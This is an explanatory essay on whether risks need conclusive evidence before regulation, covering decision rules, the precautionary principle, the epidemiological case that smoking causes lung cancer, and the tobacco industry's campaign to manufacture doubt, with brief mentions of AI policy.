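# Do risks need conclusive evidence before action? Tobacco, CFCs, climate change and AI

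## What it means to act before a risk is proved

Governments often have to decide whether to restrict a product or activity while scientists still disagree about whether it does harm. Their decisions have varied widely. In 1978 the United States banned most spray cans that used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, before measurements had confirmed the ozone loss that chemists predicted. By contrast, medical committees in Britain and the United States had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, but for decades afterwards most governments relied mainly on warnings and partial limits on advertising. Scientists have grown more certain since 1990 that humans are warming the climate, but countries have been slow to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence (AI), where advocates of evidence-based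 AI policy want far-reaching rules to rest on a high standard of evidence.

So the strength of the evidence alone cannot explain when governments act. Comparing the cases requires a few tools, most of which predate the AI debate and some of which are still disputed.

### Four dates

"They acted early" and "they acted too late" are hard to assess until one knows which events the speaker is comparing. For any hazard it helps to keep four dates apart:

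- the first credible warning;
- expert agreement, when the evidence becomes conclusive, meaning that nearly all qualified experts accept that the hazard is real and what causes it;
- the first binding rule, meaning a law, regulation or treaty duty that requires a change in behaviour, as opposed to a warning, a pledge or a study;
- the first rule that changed outcomes, such as how many people smoke or how much of a gas reaches the air.

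The dates need not fall in that order, and the last can be hard to determine, as the history of leaded petrol shows. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), Andersen and Clubb recount that an Australian doctor identified children's special vulnerability to lead about a century ago, and that fuel makers began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s. Petrol held about 1 gram of lead per litre until the 1970s, and a European limit of 0.4 grams came in 1981. Germany began taxing leaded and unleaded petrol differently in 1985, several neighbours copied it, and new cars began to need catalytic converters, which made leaded fuel less attractive. When the European Union banned leaded petrol in 2000, hardly anyone protested, and the ban probably changed less than the earlier, less strict measures had.

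### False alarms and missed hazards

Someone who must decide before the evidence is conclusive can make two kinds of mistake. They can act against a hazard that turns out to be absent or much smaller than feared (a false alarm), or fail to act on one that turns out to be real (a missed hazard).

With the same evidence, reducing false alarms means missing more real hazards, and vice versa. Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 substances, of which 100 are dangerous, with a test that flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The regulator gets 45 false alarms and misses 20 hazards. If the regulator makes the cut-off stricter, so that the test flags only 1% of harmless substances, false alarms fall to 9 but missed hazards rise to about 44 (assuming that test scores follow the usual bell curve). Only better data, from larger samples or longer follow-up, can reduce both errors.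 Demanding more proof before acting therefore means accepting more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms, unless someone is also collecting better data.

### The break-even rule

How should one trade the errors off? A simple answer comes from expected value. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, L the loss if it is, e the share of that loss which the action would prevent, and C the cost of the action. Acting pays on average when

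p × L × e > C

The rule comes from comparing the expected costs of the two errors. Acting on a false alarm wastes C. Failing to act on a real hazard gives up a saving of L × e but avoids spending C, so its net cost is L × e − C. Acting is better when p × (L × e − C) is greater than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to the line above.

If an action costs 1 and would prevent half of a loss of 100, it is worth taking when the probability of the hazard exceeds 1 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 2%. At a probability of 10%, the action prevents an average loss of 5, so research that raised the probability to 99% would not change the decision. If the action cost 40, the threshold would be 80%, and if it cost more than 50, even certainty would not justify it. Requiring 95% certainty before acting therefore implies that the action costs nearly as much as all the harm it could prevent. That is sometimes true, but people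 who ask for proof seldom defend their position as a claim about costs.

The inputs are often rough estimates. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), describes a dispute over arsenic in drinking water. A stricter standard would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives annually or more than a hundred. The cost per life saved could therefore be $40 million or less than $2 million, and the decision depended on a number of lives that toxicologists could not supply. Sunstein later set out comparable calculations for the ozone and climate treaties. Andersen and Clubb give a reason to expect estimates of L, the loss from inaction, to be too low. The costs of prevention are tangible and soon fall on identifiable firms, while the costs of inaction are widely spread and come later, and analysts leave out whatever they cannot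 yet price. For example, standard estimates of the damage from leaded petrol counted children's lost IQ but omitted heart disease in adults.

Risk estimates can omit losses because nobody has thought of them. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, a November 2026 paper, discusses the argument that precaution is warranted when one option has well-understood consequences and the other depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, adding up only the known risks will make the less familiar option look better than it is.

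The rule also treats a sure loss and an equal expected loss as the same, which most people do not. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between losing $20 for certain and running a 1% risk of losing $1,980. The gamble has a slightly smaller expected loss ($19.80), yet most people would take the sure loss. They buy insurance for the same reason. A government that shares this attitude will act somewhat below the break-even point.

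Whether to act now or wait for more evidence also depends on how much would be lost by waiting. Suppose that p in the example is 5%, well above the threshold, but that a study will settle the question within a year. Acting now has a 95% chance of wasting the cost, an expected waste of 0.95 units. Waiting does damage only if the hazard is real, in which case the delay forfeits some of the 50 units that action would have saved. If it forfeits a tenth of them, the expected loss from waiting is 0.25 units, and waiting is better. If it forfeits all of them, because the harm is irreversible and arrives within the year, the expected loss is 2.5 units, and acting at once is better. The two options are equal when the delay forfeits 38% of the savings. This assumes that the action costs the same next year and that nobody can recover the money once it is spent. Early action looks better where a government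 can easily lift a restriction.

Irreversible harm is a reason to act early, and the prospect of better evidence is a reason to wait only if that evidence is likely to arrive soon. Lead emitted during the twentieth century remains in urban topsoil and still gets back into the air, so each year spent waiting for better evidence added lead that later rules could not remove.

When nobody can estimate p even roughly, some writers use the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies it to AI. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the rule to cases in which probabilities are unknown, the precaution is sure to avert catastrophe, it requires giving up very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that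 almost any sensible decision rule would lead to the same choice under those conditions, so we can learn little from such cases about how to decide harder ones.

### How strong is strong enough?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists cannot leave value judgements entirely to others. This complicates the break-even rule, under which scientists seem only to estimate p, while whoever answers for the consequences supplies the rest. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch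 of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had thought about the problem that way.

The conventional 5% significance level is also a choice about how often to accept a false alarm, and Rudner quotes a textbook's admission that there is "nothing sacred" about it.

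The obvious objection is that scientists could report the probability of a hypothesis and leave others to decide whether to accept it. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which requires the same judgement. This looks like the weakest step in his argument, because a scientist can report a range, and show how it shifts with the assumptions, without choosing a cut-off suited to drugs or to buckles. Other critics, as Steel records, complain that Rudner equates accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. Katie Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right about the original argument but rebuilds its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. The conclusion seems hard to resist in their case, because a committee that must write either "causes" or "does not cause"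 has to decide how much evidence is enough, and the two kinds of error will not usually be equally bad.

The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had run some of the main studies of smoking with Richard Doll, took a practical approach to the problem. In *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture to specialists in occupational medicine, Hill (1965) set out nine aspects of an association to consider before calling it causal, including its strength, its consistency across studies and whether the harm rises with the dose. Later readers turned the nine into a checklist, though Hill had said that none was indispensable. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* points out that he did not mean them as grounds for dismissing a suspected cause.

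One of Hill's own cases shows that he could accept evidence of a hazard without knowing its mechanism. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners of a nickel refinery in South Wales, sixteen died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, when one death would have been expected from national rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when less than one death would have been expected. Nobody had identified the agent, and animal experiments had offered no clue until shortly before the lecture. Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

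The lecture ends with a passage on action. On scientific grounds, Hill held, the judgement should be "utterly independent of what hangs upon it", which puts him at odds with Rudner. In practice, however, he expected different standards for different measures:

- Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnancy, because little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong.
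- Fair evidence might justify replacing an industrial oil that probably causes cancer with one that does not.
- Very strong evidence should come before making people burn a fuel they dislike, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoy.

Even the last standard, he added, did not mean "crossing every 't', and swords with every critic".

Hill's scale resembles the break-even rule but leaves out L, so the threshold moves only with C, the burden on the people affected. Under the full rule, fairly modest evidence would justify some measures against a habit that kills a large share of those who keep it up, however fond people are of it. But Hill's scale better reflects that compulsion in private life is a distinct kind of burden, which voters will count even if economists do not.

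### The precautionary principle and the charge of paralysis

The precautionary principle holds that lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection. Its best-known statement is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which asks states to take a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", it says, such uncertainty "shall not be used as a reason" to put off affordable steps that would protect the environment.

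The wording rules out only one argument for delay, that certainty is incomplete, and it keeps cost as a consideration. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Lawyers and philosophers call this a weak version of the principle. Sunstein accepts it as sensible, even a truism, but useful against interest groups that demand unambiguous proof. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. While the evidence is weak, a government might only pay for more research. As it grows stronger, the government might require firms to tell the public about the risk, and later restrict the activity itself. The early responses in such a sequence can include evidence-seeking rules, which make firms disclose, test or report so that later decisions can rest on better evidence.

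Strong versions of the precautionary principle go further and shift the burden of proof from those who say an activity is dangerous to those who say it is safe. Environmentalists, scientists and officials who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 declared that an activity's proponents should bear this burden, and they did not limit it to cases of serious or irreversible harm. The legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions of the principle, the strictest of which would prohibit any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its proponents show that it presents "no appreciable risk".

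Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Acting and not acting can both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both. Slow drug approval protects some patients from untested medicines but deprives others of medicines that would have saved them. Banning nuclear power may increase coal use. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were also carcinogens. He argues that people find the principle workable only because they focus on one danger and overlook the others.

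Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that this attacks a rule few people hold. He defines the strong principle as a presumption in favour of regulating a serious threat, which the firm behind it can overcome with evidence that the risk is acceptable. American drug approval and the licensing of doctors already work this way, and neither is generally called incoherent, even though licensing leaves some districts short of care as well as protecting patients from untrained doctors. Sachs argues that requiring regulators to prove a risk can also cause paralysis. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as it stood when he wrote, made the EPA prove "unreasonable risk" and weigh a series of alternatives before restricting a chemical, and asbestos stayed on the market. Sunstein and Sachs both cite the 1991 court decision that struck down most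 of the asbestos ban. Sunstein uses it to point out the dangers of asbestos substitutes, while Sachs uses it to show that the EPA faced an impossible demand for analysis.

Steel's answer is that a version of the precautionary principle is usable only if it does not also condemn the precaution it recommends. Among the precautions that pass this test, he prefers the cheaper ones. He applies this to climate change. If the principle is triggered by catastrophe, unchecked warming meets that condition and a carbon tax that lowers world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5% by 2050 does not, so the principle supports the tax. In his review of the book, Neil Manson points out that Steel never says what makes a loss catastrophic, or how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb et al., 2014) instead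 reserves precaution for "ruin" problems, in which a whole system can fail permanently. It puts genetically modified crops in this category but not nuclear power, though many people would reverse that judgment.

These replies show that the strong principle can be coherent, but somebody still has to choose which activities the presumption covers and how much evidence overturns it. That choice involves the trade-offs that Sunstein insists on. A burden of proof does settle what happens by default while the evidence is incomplete. Under American drug law, an untested medicine stays off the market, whereas the chemicals law that Sachs criticised allowed an untested chemical to be sold.

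## How smoking was shown to cause lung cancer, 1950 to 1964

Researchers could not run an experiment to settle whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, because they would have had to assign thousands of young people at random to smoke or abstain and hold them to it for decades. Instead, they compared people who had already chosen whether to smoke, and much of the argument in the 1950s was about whether such comparisons could ever prove a cause.

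Lung cancer had once been rare. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported that recorded annual deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis explained some of the rise but probably not all of it, since recorded deaths had climbed as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. The two main suspected causes were tobacco and air pollution from car exhaust, tarred roads and coal fires. Two German studies, from 1939 and 1943, had already compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of people without cancer. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-speaking scientists seldom cited these studies until much later, partly because of the war.

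### Looking back from patients to their habits

Doll and Hill ran a case-control study, which compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. Twenty London hospitals told them of patients admitted with lung cancer. Hospital social workers interviewed 709 of these patients about their smoking. For each one, they also interviewed a control patient without cancer, of the same sex and age group and usually in the same hospital. Doll and Hill counted as a smoker anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 were non-smokers (0.3%), compared with 27 of the 649 male controls (4.2%).

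The gap looks small because so many men smoked. *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005) puts the figure at 80% of men in Britain in 1950. The difference is clearer in the odds of being a smoker, which were 647 to 2 among the male lung cancer patients and 622 to 27 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives (647 × 27) ÷ (2 × 622), or about 14. For a rare disease, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk, which is how many times more likely the harm is among exposed people than among unexposed people. Thun, in *When truth is unwelcome*, points out that researchers in 1950 did not yet have this method. Doll and Hill instead estimated how many Londoners smoked each amount. On that basis, which they called speculative, they suggested that people over 45 who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day might have about 50 times the risk of non-smokers. The odds ratio of 14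 is also uncertain, since two more non-smokers among the male lung cancer patients would have halved it.

The American study came out a few months earlier. Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and Evarts Graham, a prominent chest surgeon and heavy smoker, studied 605 men with the main types of lung cancer. Of these men, 1.3% were non-smokers and 51% smoked more than 20 cigarettes a day. Among other male hospital patients of similar ages, the figures were 14.6% and 19%. Thun puts the relative risk in this study at nearly 7, although the percentages that Doll and Hill quote from it imply an odds ratio of about 13. Both figures are very large by the standards of epidemiology.

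A study of this kind can go wrong in several ways, and Doll and Hill tested the likeliest ones:

- The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, and might have pressed them harder about smoking. But 209 of the people they interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out not to have the disease. These patients' recorded habits matched those of the other patients and not those of the true cases.
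- Patients with chest symptoms might have exaggerated how much they smoked. Patients with other respiratory diseases, however, reported much the same habits as everyone else.
- The controls might have been unusually light smokers. Doll and Hill compared five groups of diseases other than lung cancer and found no significant difference in smoking between them.

The first check is especially persuasive because the interviewers' mistakes had created a group that would have looked like heavy smokers only if the interviews were biased.

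The risk also rose with the amount smoked. Among male smokers, 26% of the lung cancer patients had smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls. Doll and Hill ruled out the possibility that the disease caused the smoking, because the smoking always came first. They could think of no common cause that would lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer.

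Doll and Hill reported one anomaly and left it unexplained. If smoke causes lung cancer, people who inhale it should be at greater risk, yet 62% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67% of the controls. Doll and Hill also did not know which substance was responsible. The only carcinogen anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticide sprayed on the crop.

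Thun recounts that both men smoked and had expected road tar and exhaust to be to blame. Doll was surprised at how reluctant other scientists were to accept the conclusion. Many of them smoked too, but they also had professional reasons for doubt, because case-control studies were new to most doctors and explanations based on statistical correlation had little standing in medicine. According to *Medicine and the Public*, earlier work by the British pathologist Ernest Kennaway also pointed to cigarettes but carried little weight for that reason.

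### Following healthy people forward

The remedy was to record people's smoking before they fell ill, then wait to see who developed lung cancer. That way, neither people's memories nor their diagnoses could distort the record of who smoked. These studies, now called cohort studies, also measure death rates directly.

Doll and Hill asked British doctors about their smoking and followed 40,701 of them. By 1956 they had four and a half years of results, which Burney (1959), the head of the US Public Health Service, summarised for American doctors in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*. Among men aged 35 and over, 1,714 had died, 84 of them from lung cancer. The yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 among non-smokers, 47 among light smokers, 86 among moderate smokers and 166 among heavy smokers. The rate for heavy smokers was about 24 times the rate for non-smokers, though this ratio was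 only approximate because so few non-smokers had died of the disease.

E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, of the American Cancer Society, followed 187,783 white American men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months, during which 448 died of lung cancer. The annual death rate from lung cancer was 12.8 per 100,000 among men who had never smoked and 127.2 among those who had smoked only cigarettes, a ratio of 10 to 1. When Hammond and Horn counted only the best-confirmed cases and left out a type of tumour less closely linked to smoking, the rate among men who smoked more than two packs a day was 64 times the rate among men who had never smoked.

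In the same set of confirmed cases, the death rate was 157 per 100,000 among men who still smoked a pack or more a day and 60.5 among men who had once smoked that much but had stopped at least ten years earlier. Among lighter smokers, the rates were 58 and 8. This comparison was as close as anyone could get to an experiment, although the men had chosen for themselves whether to stop.

A third study, by Harold Dorn of the National Cancer Institute, covered more than 240,000 holders of US government life insurance. Regular cigarette smokers again died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. Air pollution could not explain differences this large. Burney reported that smokers had more lung cancer than non-smokers in every controlled study, whether the subjects were city dwellers, country people, industrial workers, men or women.

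### The objections of Berkson and Fisher

By the late 1950s most critics accepted that smokers got more lung cancer but disputed the reason. Two of these critics were eminent statisticians, Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota and R. A. Fisher in Britain. Fisher had invented much of modern statistics and was also a geneticist.

Berkson noticed that in the cohort studies smokers died more often from a wide variety of diseases, which nobody had supposed to share a cause. To him this suggested a fault in the comparison. Burney quotes three explanations that he offered:

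- The association might be spurious, produced by subtle biases in who entered the studies and how doctors recorded deaths.
- Non-smokers might be "biologically self-protective" people, who resist disease better in general.
- Smoking might speed up the "rate of living", so that smokers were biologically older than their years.

Under the third explanation, smoking still shortens life. The first was a serious worry, because if sick smokers were more likely to enter a study than sick non-smokers, smoking would look deadlier than it was. But this sort of bias should fade as the study goes on and people who were healthy at the start fall ill. In several of the cohort studies, the gap in death rates grew over time, particularly for lung cancer. The sizes of the differences also weaken Berkson's point about the range of diseases. A general bias or a general frailty should raise deaths from most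 causes by similar proportions, but in Dorn's study the excess was greatest for lung cancer. Tobacco smoke also contains many substances, which could well do more than one kind of harm.

In a 1958 letter to *Nature*, Fisher argued that genes influence whether and what people smoke, and that the same genetic differences may also affect their susceptibility to cancer. Genes would then be a confounder, a third factor linked to both smoking and cancer that could make smoking seem to cause cancer. His evidence was a study of twins, in which identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins did.

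The twin data suggested that genes affect smoking, but not that the same genes cause lung cancer. In the United States the age-adjusted lung cancer death rate among white men rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956. An inherited trait could not easily explain this rise, because genes do not spread through a population that fast. A defender of Fisher's theory could attribute the rise to car exhaust and the difference between smokers and non-smokers to genes, and could add that people who quit have better genes than those who do not. These explanations were possible, but little evidence supported them.

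### Cornfield's reply

In January 1959, the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues, including Hammond and Wynder, gave the most general answer. They asked what a hidden trait would have to be like to produce the whole association between smoking and lung cancer if smoking itself had no effect.

Suppose that the trait multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by k, that a share a of smokers have it, and that a share b of non-smokers have it. Take the risk of someone without the trait as 1. The average risk among smokers is then 1 + a(k − 1), and among non-smokers it is 1 + b(k − 1). The relative risk that a study would observe, R, is the first divided by the second:

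R = [1 + a(k − 1)] ÷ [1 + b(k − 1)]

Multiplying out and solving for a gives

a = R × b + (R − 1) ÷ (k − 1)

The last term is always positive when smokers have the higher risk, so a must be greater than R × b. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

Suppose 10% of non-smokers have a trait that multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. For the trait to explain why smokers' risk is nine times as high, the share of smokers who have it would need to be a = 0.9 + 8 ÷ (k − 1), which is always above 90%. Since a cannot exceed 100%, the trait would have to multiply the risk at least 81 times, even if every smoker had it. A trait shared by more than one in nine non-smokers could not explain the association at all, because more than 100% of smokers would need it.

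A rarer trait could produce a ninefold difference if, for example, it occurred in 1% of non-smokers and 51% of smokers and raised the risk 20 times. But it would then be about 51 times as common among smokers, and would have a stronger link to lung cancer than smoking itself appeared to have. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes Cornfield and his colleagues, who wrote that no such agent "has been found or suggested". To explain the 24-fold difference among British doctors, the trait would have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. It would also have to become more common, or more dangerous, with each step up in the number of cigarettes smoked.

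Later writers sometimes give a looser version of the argument. *The impossible confounder*, which applies it to claims about COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that the confounder's links to exposure and to disease multiply to at least the observed ratio. A trait that is three times as common among smokers and triples the risk would meet this requirement for a ninefold association. Yet if 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had it, it would produce a relative risk of only 1.33. The 1959 argument requires each link on its own to be at least as large as the whole association, which is why it was so hard to rebut.

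The inequality does not prove that smoking causes cancer or rule out confounding, and it assumes that the observed ratio is free of bias. Suppose that 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers had a trait that made lung cancer five times as likely. The trait alone would produce a relative risk of 1.44, and if the two effects multiply, a true relative risk of about 6 would look like 9. That is a substantial error, but it would hardly change anyone's view of cigarettes. Had the observed ratio been 1.5, the same trait could have explained nearly all of it, and Fisher's objection would have been very hard to answer without an experiment.

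### Two committees and their criteria

There was also evidence from tissue and animals, though it was less consistent. Thun reports that Wynder and Graham painted tar from cigarette smoke on the skin of mice, and about half had developed tumours after an average of 71 weeks. In 1955 another researcher found benzpyrene, a known carcinogen, in cigarette smoke. But attempts to give animals lung cancer by making them breathe smoke had failed. One experimenter who had exposed mice, rats and hamsters for five years called this a striking negative result.

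In a report published in March 1962, the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body of senior doctors in London, concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer. It considered rival explanations, including inherited constitution and air pollution, and judged that a causal link was the simplest account of the evidence.

In the United States, Luther Terry, Burney's successor as Surgeon General, appointed a committee of ten scientists. *Blowing Smoke*, a history from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, records that the tobacco industry had approved their appointments. The committee's report of January 1964 stated that statistical methods cannot prove that an association is causal, and that the question is "a matter of judgment". It named five criteria to guide that judgement, none of them sufficient alone. A year later, Hill included all five among his nine aspects of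 an association.

| Criterion | What it asks | What the committee had for lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Every case-control study of men showed an association |
| Strength | How large is the relative risk? | About 11 for smokers in seven cohort studies |
| Specificity | Is the exposure tied to this disease in particular? | A far larger excess than for most other causes of death |
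| Temporal relationship | Does the exposure come first? | Smoking began decades before the disease |
| Coherence | Does a causal link fit the other known facts? | Risk rose with the amount smoked and was lower in people who had stopped |

The committee gave more weight to strength and coherence than to its other criteria, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a historical study of how the committee reasoned. Specificity was a problem because, as Berkson had pointed out, smokers also died more often of other things. The same history gives a combined odds ratio of 5.4 from 25 case-control studies, with individual results from 0.8 to 35.4, so the studies agreed much better on the direction of the effect than on its size. The committee also set aside two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among smokers. They compared the company's workers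 with the general population, but employed people are healthier than average, and the company had no record of which workers smoked.

Some of the most telling evidence on coherence came from autopsies. The pathologist Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues examined the airways of 402 men without knowing who had smoked. The most severe change they looked for, short of invasive cancer, was a thickened lining that had lost its cilia (the fine hairs that clear the airways) and consisted wholly of abnormal cells. They never found it in men who had not smoked regularly. It appeared in 4.3% of the tissue sections from men who had smoked one to two packs a day, 11.4% from heavier smokers, and 14.3% from men who had died of lung cancer. The committee thought that some of these changes were probably an early stage of the disease, which supplied part of the missing explanation of how smoke led to tumours.

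Later studies had also largely cleared up the puzzle about inhaling. Four case-control studies of men, all done after Doll and Hill's, found that cigarette smokers who inhaled did have more lung cancer than those who didn't.

An early draft of the committee's cancer chapter, by a surgeon and geneticist, put much more emphasis on genetic and constitutional factors than the final version did. Donald Shopland, who worked on the report, told the Cancer History Project that the chapter was in disarray by late summer 1963, and that the epidemiologist Leonard Schuman took 30 days off from his job to rework it around the population studies.

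In 1964, nobody yet knew which substances in smoke caused lung cancer, how they caused it, or why most heavy smokers never developed it. Experimenters had not produced the disease in animals with tobacco smoke or tar, except possibly in one dog. The committee also did not call smoking addictive.

### When was the matter settled?

In *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, the Dutch physician Korteweg (1956) wrote that mathematical proof would never be possible. Before acting against smoking, he argued, officials should be satisfied that there were strong indications against it and that some other factor was very unlikely to be the main cause. He thought the indications were very strong and noted that every attempt to clear smoking of blame had failed, but he still had reservations about how the studies had selected their subjects.

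An official could reasonably have called the matter settled soon afterwards. By the end of 1956, case-control studies from several countries were consistent with two cohort studies, which avoided the main weaknesses of the case-control method. In June 1957 an American study group, set up by two government institutes and two medical charities, judged the causal link established "beyond reasonable doubt". In the same month Britain's Medical Research Council called the relationship one of direct cause and effect. Most of the evidence these bodies relied on was still central to the case in 1964.

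The argument for waiting until 1964 is that several good objections still had no full answer in 1957. The British doctors study was based on 84 lung cancer deaths. No one had explained the finding about inhaling, Fisher had yet to set out his evidence from twins, and Cornfield did not reply until 1959. Officials were also cautious. *Tobacco and the invention of quitting* quotes Burney's 1957 testimony, which described "excessive" smoking as one of the causes of lung cancer. He did not name smoking as the principal cause of the increase until 1959. By 1964 there were seven cohort studies, one of them with more than a million people, as well as Auerbach's autopsies.

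1957 seems the better date for settling the narrower question of whether heavy cigarette smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher's objection needed checking, but it could be true only if there were an extraordinary gene. Later studies made the estimates firmer but did not change the answer. Experts came to agree later, probably between 1959 and 1964, though this is harder to date. The 1964 committee mainly added the agreement of ten scientists whom the cigarette companies had found acceptable as judges.

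## Why cigarette regulation lagged decades behind the proof

When the Surgeon General's committee reported in January 1964, American cigarette companies had been telling the public for ten years that nobody had proved a link between smoking and lung cancer. Congress responded by requiring a nine-word warning on the packet, and it gave no federal agency general authority over cigarettes until 2009. The delay was due partly to the companies' campaign and partly to the early laws, which stopped states and federal agencies from doing more.

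### How the companies kept the question open

Most of the evidence about the campaign comes from the companies' own files, which lawsuits and whistleblowers made public, mainly in the 1990s. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of these files. The US government used such files to sue the main manufacturers and two of their trade bodies for racketeering. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found the defendants liable in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld most of her judgment in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009).

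The campaign began in December 1953, after Wynder and Graham's experiments on mice had alarmed smokers. The presidents of five companies met to plan a response and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They also agreed that no company would hint that its cigarettes were less dangerous than a rival's. The firm with the safest product normally has a strong motive to advertise a hazard, but the agreement removed it. In 1958 a Philip Morris scientist wrote that a manufacturer with the nerve to admit the danger would have "a wealth of ammunition" against competitors without safer cigarettes. The memo is one of some 1,200 extracts in *Tobacco Explained* (Bates and Rowell, 2004), compiled for the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health. Because campaigners chose the extracts, they are better evidence of what particular employees thought than of how common such views were.

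On 4 January 1954 the companies published *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at about 43 million people. They wrote that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and that the statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They said they believed their products were harmless and would pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to Bates and Rowell, an early draft also included a promise never to sell a product shown to cause serious disease, but the drafters cut it.

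Parts of the statement were defensible at the time. Neither of the first large cohort studies had published results, and Kessler accepted that scientists did not reach a consensus until the 1964 report. But the companies held the same position for more than forty years, even as the evidence changed.

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee helped cigarette companies argue that the science was unsettled. Hill & Knowlton ran it from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The committee paid reputable scientists for genuine work, much of it on the biology of disease and little of it on whether cigarettes were to blame. Janet Brown, a lawyer for one of the companies, defended this policy in 1968. She argued that funding research on tobacco would concede that the existing evidence was serious enough to warrant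 it, while funding general cancer research let the companies keep arguing that science did not yet understand the disease. Each grant therefore supported the claim that more research was needed, whatever the result. CSTS makes the broader charge that governments, universities and health charities also came to prefer paid research to action.

Lawyers helped to choose the experts. The committee's successor, the Council for Tobacco Research, funded "special projects" meant to produce favourable results and witnesses for court cases. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) uses leaked papers from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson to examine the lawyers' part in selecting projects. Publicists then emphasised whatever disagreement there was. In 1968, Carl Thompson of Hill & Knowlton advised that the best stories for an industry magazine cast doubt on whether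 smoking caused disease, under headlines such as "Controversy! Contradiction! Other Factors! Unknowns!"

The companies also set a standard of proof that no study of human beings could meet. They asked for laboratory or clinical proof of the mechanism and dismissed epidemiology as mere statistics. In a 1976 document, staff at British American Tobacco (BAT) wrote that the industry had retreated behind "impossible demands for 'scientific proof'", though law and politics had never required such proof before acting. The staff called such a demand "usually the first reaction of the guilty", a remark that S. J. Green, a senior scientist at BAT, repeated in 1980.

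The best-known document is a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal containing the sentence "Doubt is our product". It describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* gives context that is usually omitted when the line is quoted. Marketing staff were proposing to put editorial text about smoking and health into cigarette advertisements, and the company later tested such advertisements for its Kool brand. A companion paper listed removing the "false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer as an objective. The marketers may have believed the conviction was false, or may only have written as if they did, so the proposal is good evidence of the plan to create doubt but weaker evidence of deliberate lying.

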